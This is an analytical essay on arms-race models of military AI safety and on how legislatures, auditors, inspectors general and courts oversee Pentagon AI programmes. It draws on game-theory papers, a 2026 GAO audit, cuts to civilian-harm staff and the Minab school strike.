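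The comparison seems to show that openness raises the risk by 17 percentage points. However, a defence ministry usually has some idea of its own capability, so a more realistic alternative to openness is that each state knows its own capability and not its rival's. In that case, with e = 1, a state with capability c chooses a safety level of c/2, and the average risk is again 67 per cent. Telling the rival makes no difference on average. It does make a difference with other values, as the formulas show:

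| Range of capabilities | Enmity (e) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, capability varies more while safety still runs only from 0 to 1, so cutting corners matters less to the result. Here openness raises the risk between bitter rivals from 33 to 42 per cent. In the third row, where the rivals are less hostile, openness lowers the risk.

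Openness about capabilities is most dangerous when the two states are nearly level. For example, if their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, with e = 1, and both states know these figures, they know that a small cut in safety could decide the race, and the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.05. If each knows only its own figure, the leader assumes that its rival is probably weaker and chooses 0.45. Openness helps when the gap is wide. With capabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the leader chooses 0.5 if both figures are public, but only 0.3 if each state knows only its own.

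### When safety work is visible

The states in this model may learn each other's capabilities, but neither sees the other's safety level before choosing its own. Testing policies and published reviews would reveal something about safety effort rather than capabilities. This could help a lot if both sides could also bind themselves to that effort.

Suppose that e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.1. In an unrestrained race, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.1. If both states committed to complete safety, the leader would still win, but the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. Both would be five times better off, because their cuts to safety increased the risk of disaster without changing which state was ahead.

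A visible commitment that binds only the leader could backfire. If the leader adopted complete safety and the laggard knew it, the laggard could choose a safety level just under 0.9, win the race, and increase its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.9. When enmity is extreme (e = 1), the laggard gets nothing with or without a pact, so it has no reason to sign one unless the leader offers something else. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology races between great powers, examines one such bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

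A pact also depends on how quickly each side can detect cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good, and suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster is certain. But when the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, faster detection can make each wait for the other to stop first, and early stopping becomes possible again only when detection is faster still.

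The same two economists reach a related result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where firms can pause and resume development. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Openness about capability therefore has an advantage that the model in *Racing to the Precipice* omits, because states in that model choose only once and cannot respond to what they see. Rival armed forces watch each other for decades, so the repeated model is more realistic. But they would have to detect changes in software, and an inspection that showed a weapon had been carefully tested might also reveal how to defeat it.

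Restraint in this second model also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the risk of disaster is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither firm wants to change alone. Defence officials who see an AI failure as a local accident would have little reason to slow down, even with perfect information about their rivals.

### Luck and the loser's mistakes

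In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, the state with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They also write explicitly about states racing for a dangerous military technology. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability:

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

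Here exp is the exponential function, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20. As m increases without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

A race is usually safer when luck plays a larger part in the outcome, because a state gains less by cutting corners. Luck also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In a simulation with fairly bitter rivals (e = 0.9), Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, which measures how much small leads matter, was above about 6. Below that, public knowledge was safer, because rivals who know they are nearly level have little reason to cut safety work.

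They expect m to be low early in a technology's development and high once researchers know what works. If Scharre is right that armies gain little from better AI until they reorganise to use it, m is fairly low for military AI, and openness about capability would probably do more good than harm. But a government that thinks a six-month lead will settle the contest will act as if m were high, even if it is wrong.

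In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice any state that fields military AI can have an accident. The risk is higher when both states' safety matters, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take fewer precautions. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, luck plays no part and e = 1, the formulas give a risk of 50 per cent when only the winner's safety matters and 75 per cent when both states' safety matters equally.

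Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume in their model that democracies suffer more from a disaster than autocracies do, partly because they take more care to avoid casualties in war. States are then safer on average when a disaster would do more harm to their leaders, though a democracy takes fewer precautions when its rival is a careless autocracy than when it is another democracy. This supports the idea that domestic oversight could make a race safer, provided that officials actually face consequences for accidents.

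The paper's historical cases are less convincing than its mathematics. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, quickly built its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. By their own figures, however, most of the build-up came after the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 of these missiles. The United States had 40 at the time and more than 1,000 by 1965. The case also concerns how many missiles the United States built, and provides little evidence about how carefully it tested them.

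Some writers cite the atomic bomb as another case in which a race put pressure on safety work. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more calculations first, while American officials feared that Germany would get the bomb before them. Teller's colleagues showed that ignition was very unlikely, and the Trinity test went ahead in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so fear of losing a race to Germany cannot explain the final decision. The project shows that a large programme can keep its pace after its rival has dropped out.

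### How military AI differs from the models

These models have a single winner, while military AI covers thousands of separate systems. A state that is second to field a good drone still has a useful weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that states developing a next-generation fighter aircraft would probably cut few corners, even against a bitter rival, because they would lose little by coming second. Much of military AI resembles the fighter more than the atomic bomb. The exceptions would be systems that make a disarming first strike possible, or some future AI so capable that its first owner could dominate everyone else.

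The models also assume a single disaster that hurts both sides equally. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a warship for a target and starts a war roughly fits that assumption. But if a weapon simply fails in battle, its owner suffers most of the harm, and if it kills foreign civilians, its owner may suffer very little. A state therefore has strong selfish reasons to prevent battlefield failures, but much weaker ones to prevent foreign civilian deaths.

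Different people within a state make these choices, and they have different aims. A programme manager wants to meet a deadline, a contractor wants to be paid, and a commander wants equipment that works. Some of their decisions may have little to do with competition with China. Hegseth, for instance, defended his cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office as a way to save money.

The most doubtful assumption is that safety always reduces performance. Tests that make a weapon more reliable also make it more useful, whereas limits on when it may act can make it less effective in battle. Competition is therefore likely to put more pressure on tests of whether a weapon stays within those limits than on tests of its accuracy, although the tests of limits would reassure a rival most.

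### An experiment with paid risks

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as the models predict. They put 338 people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

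The preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more cautious than those facing 60 per cent, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so, and this held in every version of the analysis. They also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but in the two most complete versions, this result was barely statistically significant in one and not significant in the other.

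The way players responded to their rivals is partly encouraging for safeguards. When one player chose safety, the other became more likely to switch to it, so visible caution can spread, as visible recklessness can. But a setback in this experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a disaster in the models hurts both. The players also saw every move their rival made, which no defence ministry can expect to do.

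The results on falling behind are also hard to reconcile with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a wider gap makes both sides safer. A later model, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, partly explains the difference. In that model, a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. When the two are bitter enemies, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, according to a summary of this line of work by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The laggard takes more risks because it expects to lose everything if it comes second.

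### Whether armed forces gain by waiting

Civilian organisations often have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. A hospital that relies on an untested program risks lawsuits, and a company that annoys its customers risks losing them. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point and writes in a personal capacity, argues that armed forces lack many of these reasons for caution. In war even a small advantage can be valuable, so militaries prepare for the worst case and adopt new technology before they understand it well. Taxpayers pay for failed projects, and secrecy hides many errors.

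Foreign civilians may also suffer. Sullivan writes that AI tools helped Israel's forces go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Even if every target were lawful, an increase this large could greatly raise civilian deaths, because the legal test applies to the expected harm of each strike, not to the total.

This account of incentives is persuasive, but it does not show that armed forces actually adopt AI earlier than civilians do. Major American weapon programmes are slow, and Scharre says the US military is years behind leading companies in using AI. Bureaucracy may slow armed forces as much as liability slows hospitals. But it is a poor substitute for a safeguard because it delays careful and careless projects alike.

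Commanders also have a strong interest in weapons that work, because their own troops may die if a weapon fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a civilian market in which the firms that buy AI bear the costs when it is unsafe, so a developer can charge more for a safer product. In this model, competition among the buyers generally leads to more investment in safety. But a commander seldom chooses the supplier or controls the budget, so the people who suffer from an unreliable weapon may have little influence over how the manufacturer tests it.

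A lack of competition allowed poor testing of the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo, and war led to better tests only after many attacks had failed. Before the Second World War, the Navy tested the torpedo sparingly, largely to save money, and did not notice that it ran too deep. When submarine captains complained, the Navy's ordnance experts at first blamed the crews. In 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, had his men fire torpedoes through a fishing net, and the holes showed that they ran too deep. Tests in Hawaii the next year exposed a fault in the mechanism meant to set off the explosive on impact.

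The war in Ukraine has had a more mixed effect on testing. Brave1, a defence technology programme backed by the Ukrainian government, invites foreign companies to test weapons at the front. Its head has advertised that companies get feedback almost at once and need not wait months for testing permits. Sullivan objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk if the weapons fail. The programme shortens testing before use, but it also gives engineers more realistic results than a test range could. Because Ukraine is fighting for survival, its experience is weaker evidence about rivals arming in peacetime. Trials at the front are also a better test of whether weapons hit their targets than of whether they avoid starting a crisis.

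### Race language and safety thresholds

Belief in a race can weaken safeguards even if the race is exaggerated. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use talk of a race with China to replace established safety standards with looser ones. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry.

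Khlaaf and West begin with Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later developed early methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should estimate risks and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West find it ironic that people now use the nuclear arms race as a reason to abandon this approach, which developed during that race.

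Engineers often express such limits as safety integrity levels. At level 2, a safety function may fail at most 1 per cent of the times it is needed, and at level 4 at most 0.01 per cent. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the stricter limit takes 100 times as many trials without a failure. Most evaluations of large AI models test general abilities or look for harmful answers, and do not try to show that the failure rate is below a set limit. Khlaaf and West consider such evaluations a weak substitute for showing that a particular system is safe enough for a particular military task.

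Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence. It ended with the creation of a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and the Pentagon gave few details of how that office would test its systems. This fits their argument but does not show that officials lowered a threshold because of China, since, as they say, nobody had agreed on a threshold for these models.

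The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy memo is stronger evidence, because in it the Pentagon both called AI adoption a race and accepted the risks of imperfect alignment. But it is hard to tell whether the language of a race caused the Pentagon to accept those risks or merely helped to justify doing so.

Some in the armed forces have resisted too. Jane Rathbun, as the Navy's chief information officer, warned that commercial AI models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. She objected that the models could harm the Navy. Khlaaf and West think the same argument should persuade those who worry most about China. If an adversary can tamper with a hastily adopted system, skipping the checks does not put a state ahead. That argument works well for security flaws and unreliable weapons, but it does less to protect foreign civilians, who have no say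 in whether a system is ready.

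## Oversight by legislatures, auditors and inspectors

If the people who run a weapons programme also decide whether it is safe enough, pressure to keep up with a rival can weaken the safety checks. Legislators, public auditors, inspectors and judges are supposed to prevent this. They can ask officials to explain a decision and can sometimes penalise them for a bad one. Much of this work can stay classified, so in principle they can hold officials to account without revealing anything to foreign governments.

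### What overseers can see and compel

American overseers have more formal power than those of most countries, though each of them has a gap.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can compel | What the public usually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees of Congress | Classified briefings and documents | Testimony and documents, by subpoena; they can also cut or withhold money | Hearings and unclassified reports |
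| GAO, the audit office of Congress | Most Pentagon records, with weaker access to intelligence activities | Records, if necessary by going to court, but no action on its advice | Reports, minus classified details |
| Pentagon inspector general | Internal records and staff | Documents, though the secretary can block some inquiries and must then tell Congress | Reports, often with deletions |
| Federal courts | Evidence in a case, unless the government can withhold it as a state secret | Orders that bind the government | Judgments |
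| Defence Committee of the British House of Commons | Mostly unclassified evidence | Little from ministers without a vote of the whole House | Reports and the government's replies |

A subpoena usually needs the support of a committee's chair or majority, so members of the minority party can often do no more than write letters, which the recipients do not have to answer. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote one on 21 September 2026. They said recent events suggested that agencies were putting the rapid adoption of AI ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

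Congress imposes standing requirements on the Pentagon mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises military spending. The act for 2024 requires the secretary of defence to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the committees when it waives the directive's review by senior officials, and to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models.

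These duties should let a few legislators learn whether any weapon has gone through the senior review and whether officials have waived it, which the Pentagon has refused to tell journalists. None of the duties gives Congress a veto, so a committee that objects has to change the law or the budget, which can take a year.

Congress can act faster when it has already attached a condition to money. The 2026 act withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the committees unedited video of American strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs. Congress could set a similar condition for missing test results. It would work best on money that officials want for themselves, since withholding money for a weapon may do more harm to the troops who need it than to the official who hid the results.

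Inspectors general work inside a department but report to both its head and Congress. Their independence depends partly on how easily the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Pentagon's office has continued to publish critical reports since then.

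Courts have mostly declined to examine military targeting. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a case brought by relatives of two Yemeni men who, they said, had died in an American drone strike. The judges held that the choice of targets was a political question, which courts could not decide. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this result, but she called congressional oversight "a joke — and a bad one at that" and doubted that anyone outside the courts would review such decisions.

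Companies can get into court more easily than the families of those killed, because a judge can decide a contract dispute without second-guessing a military strike. The AI company Anthropic is challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and on 13 October 2026 it asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A ruling might affect which models the armed forces can buy, but it probably would not reveal how often those models make mistakes in war.

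### The British Parliament

British legislators have less power over their armed forces than American legislators have over theirs. The Commons Defence Committee can call for people and papers, but by convention ministers choose which officials will speak for them and what secret material to share. The Intelligence and Security Committee has a legal right to see secret material, but its work covers the intelligence agencies and only part of what the armed forces do, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports. Parliament approves defence spending but hardly ever rejects or changes a government's plans.

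The British system is better at making ministers answer in public. Governments normally reply in writing to every recommendation from a select committee. In December 2023, *Proceed with Caution*, a report by a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government refused and gave its reasons. The exchange did not change the policy, but anyone can read it, including officials in Beijing, who cannot read most classified briefings in Washington.

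The Ministry of Defence's own senior officers for responsible AI do most of the regular checking. They must make sure that suitable processes exist and that staff know when to refer a problem upwards. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first results and describes them as the start of a journey. The ministry presents the publication as part of its commitment to transparency, but these officers work for the organisations they check, and they decide with their colleagues what Parliament will read.

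Britain also publishes less about the harm its forces cause. Unlike the United States, it has no law requiring a yearly count of civilian casualties. British aircraft dropped thousands of munitions in the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and the ministry acknowledged one civilian death. Legislators who doubt that figure have little official data to challenge it with.

### The double black box

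Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) why AI makes oversight harder. The first black box is the secrecy that already hides national security agencies' decisions from most outsiders. Many AI systems are a second, because even their developers cannot fully explain how they reach a result. A legislator who gains access to an agency's secrets may therefore find that nobody there can explain what its AI system did.

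Suppose a committee wants to know why the rocket-launcher program marked a school bus. Its members first need clearance to see the video, the alert and the commander's orders. They may then find that the supplier has replaced the model since the strike, or that nobody saved the settings. Even if engineers have the original model and can reproduce the error, they may be unable to explain it.

Deeks is concerned with whether agencies using AI still act lawfully and competently, give reasons for their actions and answer for them. She also worries that officials inside the government, such as generals and government lawyers, may rely on a system without understanding it, and so may give Congress an honest explanation that is wrong.

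Answers to a GAO survey of Pentagon organisations illustrate both problems. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps said tools for responsible AI were not available on its classified systems. The Air Force said suppliers revealed too little about their models' data, algorithms or characteristics. In the second case, commercial secrecy hides the model from the government itself, even where its mathematics might be explainable.

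One of Deeks's proposals borrows from the law on covert action, under which the president must approve a secret operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees. Congress could require something similar for the riskiest uses of AI. A named senior official would have to take responsibility, and legislators would at least know that a system existed. But covert operations are few, whereas the Pentagon has hundreds of AI projects that suppliers update constantly. Someone would have to decide which ones were risky enough to report, and officials in a hurry would have a reason to set a high threshold.

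Deeks also looks for help outside the usual institutions, such as from technology companies and allied governments. Allies seem more promising than companies for checking accuracy, because they often share targets and intelligence with the United States and do not depend on the Pentagon for revenue. They can ask for test results before their own forces rely on a system, though they will rarely publish them.

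Overseers can sometimes judge an AI system by its error rate without understanding its mathematics, as a transport regulator can judge a driver by accidents. To make this possible, the armed forces must record what the system recommended, which version made the recommendation, what the operator did with it and what was actually on the ground. Keeping such records is ordinary administration, so officials are responsible if they are missing, however opaque the algorithm is.

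### Whether oversight makes a state stronger

The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues that oversight can help a democracy compete with other states. In his 2012 article *A Boom with Review* and 2014 book *Democracy Declassified*, he starts from the dilemma that a government at odds with a rival needs secrets, but can use the power to keep them to hide corruption and incompetence. Citizens who suspect this will be slower to support the government when it asks for money or sacrifice.

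His solution is to review secrets after the event. Officials keep a plan secret while it matters, knowing that a legislative committee, a journalist or a freedom of information request will probably expose it later. This expectation deters some abuse, and citizens who know this can trust the government a little more in the meantime. The country therefore gets public support without revealing the plan to its rival.

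To test this, Colaresi compared democracies by their legislatures' powers to investigate national security, their freedom of information laws and the freedom of their press. Democracies with stronger oversight were more likely to prevail in international disputes. The result contradicts the common belief that a country in a serious contest must do without oversight.

The comparison is still between countries that differ in many ways. States with strong legislatures and a free press also tend to be rich, with capable civil services and powerful allies, any of which could help them win. They may also choose their disputes more carefully. If so, oversight improves their record partly by keeping them out of disputes they would probably lose, which would be good for peace but is different from helping them fight better.

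The deterrent depends on discovery while somebody can still be punished. Let G be what an official gains from hiding a bad test result, and L the loss if the official is caught and punished. Let p be the chance that overseers find out, and q the chance that the official is still within their reach when they do. Hiding the result is a bad bet if:

p × q × L > G

Suppose G is 1, L is 5, p is 60 per cent and q is 50 per cent. The expected penalty is 1.5, which exceeds G and is enough to deter officials from hiding a result. If the armed forces keep no record of what an AI system recommended and p falls to 30 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 0.75, which is too low to deter them. These numbers are invented, but keeping p and q high is a real difficulty for military AI. Missing records lower p, and slow audits lower q because appointees often leave within a few years.

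Even if Colaresi is right that oversight makes a state stronger, greater strength need not bring stability. A government that can raise more money for its forces and win more disputes is a more formidable opponent. In Richardson's terms, public trust would weaken restraint at home, and a rival that noticed might react more strongly. Oversight would instead improve stability if leaders who expect a review avoid reckless deployments and badly chosen fights.

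Colaresi's comparison also provides little evidence about a contest between a democracy and an autocracy such as China. The Chinese armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and China's legislature does not investigate them independently. American oversight might make American forces stronger and more careful without slowing the Chinese programme.

### What GAO found in 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, 14 October 2026) is the fullest public account of how the Pentagon supervises its own AI. A Senate committee requested it in the report accompanying its defence authorisation bill for 2025. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. During that time Hegseth took over the department and issued a new AI strategy, so parts of the report describe an organisation that had already changed.

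GAO measured the Pentagon against standards the Pentagon had set for itself. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, users' trust in a system, safeguards throughout a product's life, how requirements are written, cooperation with allies and others, and a trained workforce. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort.

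The tenets are weaker than they sound. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that they amounted to a memo and not a department instruction, although people who build AI at the Pentagon understood them to matter. The meaning of "Responsible AI" can also change. GAO records that, under the January 2026 strategy, the term includes using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. An office could follow the new definition closely without improving how it tests its systems.

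GAO asked 10 Pentagon organisations, including the armed services, three agencies and two commands, about one AI project each. The projects included systems that recognise targets automatically. Every organisation had taken at least one step towards the governance tenet, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities such as reviews.

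| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in using it in operations? | Six yes, four no |
| Do its requirements match the responsible-AI tenets? | Four said they did not |
| Will anyone monitor its outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

Some of these answers are less alarming than they look, partly because some projects were at an early stage. A team that found risks may also have searched harder than one that found none, so the four offices that identified no risks could be more worrying than those that did.

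Press accounts differ on how the requirements for the four projects failed to match the tenets. KJZZ reports that the requirements were not "aligned" with the tenets, which could mean that they conflicted. EconoTimes reports that officials said no requirements matched, which suggests that the requirements omitted the tenets. An omission would be less serious than a conflict, but it would still matter because a supplier has little reason to meet a standard that is not in its contract.

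A survey this small can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher, so GAO looked at fewer than 3 per cent of them. If GAO had chosen 10 projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. GAO did not choose at random, and it cautioned that its results do not describe the whole department.

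The answers were also self-reported, and date from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy required the department to move faster. An official who did not know about monitoring may have had a colleague who did. But officials have a reason to make their projects look orderly to an auditor, so an admission of ignorance is probably more reliable than a claim that all is well.

In 2023 the Pentagon authorised 10 posts for responsible AI, including one for an ethicist, in the office of its chief digital and AI officer. By February 2026 it had filled three. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. That reorganisation had moved the office down a level in August 2025, so it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. By the Pentagon's own count, 29 of its 64 lines of effort on responsible AI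 were still incomplete in April 2026.

The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Its officials attributed the gap to other tasks, including guidance on generative AI. The gap mattered because many of the lines of effort were too broad for one office, as the Department of Defense recognised in its 2022 plan. Officials from four organisations told GAO that they had faced problems during this period that cooperation could have eased. The Joint Staff, for example, struggled to coordinate its share of the plan.

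Staff shortages and missed meetings weaken the claim that a central authority at the Pentagon checks how its many organisations apply the principles, and a foreign analyst can see this in the same report. They do not prove that any weapon is unsafe, because an army with a useless policy office could still have an excellent testing range.

### Cuts to civilian protection

Overseers can learn whether AI contributes to unlawful or mistaken killing only if somebody investigates the deaths. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for better mapping of where civilians were before an attack and more careful analysis of the risks. The plan also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train forces and study past mistakes, and federal law requires the Pentagon to operate it.

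The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the plan in May 2026 and found that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives, which were due by the end of 2025. The department had stopped paying for a data platform to track civilian harm, and the senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Staff, including key people at the centre, had left or moved to other work. Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون*, an Arabic account of reporting by The Intercept, adds that the review raised doubts about whether the department was complying with its own policies, which rest on federal law.

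Wes Bryant, who used to lead the centre's assessments of civilian harm, called the inspector general's review a whitewash because it ignored what he described as a deliberate attempt to shut the work down. He estimated that about 90 per cent of the posts had gone. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which also draws on The Intercept, reports that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 and that the team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fell from 10 to one.

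*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an AI assistant that the Pentagon developed to speed up some of the same work. Software could help a small team search old reports or compare satellite images. But if it relies on the same outdated information as the targeting system, it could repeat the error it is supposed to catch, and fewer people remain who might notice.

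Reports required by law can still omit information that overseers need. Section 1057 of an earlier defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly account of civilian casualties. For 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that this figure excludes everyone who died in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The law also does not require the Pentagon to report whether AI contributed to a death.

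### The school at Minab

The 2026 war with Iran became the most serious test of whether overseers could determine what part AI played in civilian deaths. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli strikes, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times put the death toll at at least 168, including more than 100 children under 12. American military investigators said US forces had probably fired the missile.

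The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images indicates that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the attack, the school had a website and active social media accounts, so a search of public sources could have identified it as a school.

Nobody has publicly established whether AI helped to select the school. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether its forces had used AI, including the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target. The original Maven project detects and identifies objects in images and video, and helps commands direct analysts to those objects. Truthout refers to reports that service members used AI to help choose the school and ignored warnings about faulty targeting. Those reports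 remain allegations, and the military's use of Maven elsewhere does not confirm them.

AI might have contributed in several ways. A recognition program could have labelled the building as military, a planning tool could have prioritized an old entry from a target list, or a tool for spotting civilians could have missed the children. People could also have made the whole mistake from an outdated file. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, from retraining a model to cleaning a database, so the armed forces also have a practical reason to answer the legislators' question.

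Real accountability after a military error can fail to persuade a rival state that it was an error. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists, after the CIA mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have warned planners still listed the embassy's old address. The CIA's director explained the error to Congress, the agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid compensation. The Chinese government still refused to accept that the bombing was an accident.

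In the Minab case, ordinary secrecy has so far kept the answer from the public. Truthout reports that the Pentagon has not released its investigation and that the remaining staff of the Civilian Protection Center may not examine the strike. Nobody outside the government has got far enough for an opaque algorithm to be the obstacle.

The use of AI could make military attacks harder to investigate. At a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that the military had limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to mistaken attacks on civilians. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that some systems would be hard to audit afterwards. Witnesses also doubted that a person who approves targets very quickly exercises much control.

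Klasing proposed adding AI's involvement to the yearly casualty reports, according to Military Times. This would take little work and would require someone to check in each investigation whether AI was involved. The reports would also need to define involvement, since a program that sorts emails and one that nominates targets could both have played some part in a strike. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wanted the Pentagon to check how accurately its systems had identified targets across thousands of strikes. That would reveal more than investigating a single disaster, because it would also count the correct identifications.

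### Whether oversight has changed any programme

Outside pressure has led to the cancellation of a badly performing automated weapon before. In the early 1980s the US Army was buying the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun whose radar and computer were supposed to find and track aircraft automatically. Members of Congress and journalists criticised it for years. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme in August 1985, after realistic tests had shown little improvement over existing weapons. The Army had already spent about 1.8 billion dollars on it. Critics had test results that anyone could understand, and Congress controlled the programme's funding.

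Nothing comparable is on the public record for current military AI. Congress may have altered or stopped projects in classified sessions without outsiders knowing. The visible effects of oversight are mostly on documents and committees. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's AI strategies lacked parts of a comprehensive plan, such as a full description of resources and risks, and it later closed one of its recommendations after the Pentagon published a new strategy in 2023. The same audit found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones. GAO has also noted that the Pentagon is exempt from submitting the AI inventories required of other agencies.

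The Pentagon has been slower to act on recommendations that required more than a new document. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. Its recommendation to assign responsibility for identifying these workers and set a timetable was still open in May 2026, and GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act. The department accepted GAO's two new recommendations, to give the responsible-AI council a charter and to address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed, so the delay means little.

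The council started meeting again in August 2025, while GAO was examining it. The audit may have prompted this, as audits often lead to changes before their findings are published, but the timing is the only evidence. The council could stop meeting again once the audit ends.

Turning policy into law would make it harder to abandon. One bill before the U.S. Congress refers to the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan as it stood on 1 January 2025, so officials could not change the law's meaning by rewriting the plan. Ayoub (2026) warns in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that the rush to adopt AI without oversight and safeguards could endanger civil liberties and lives. But a statute may achieve little when a department complies only on paper. For example, the Pentagon kept the civilian protection centre that the law required, but with only nine people.

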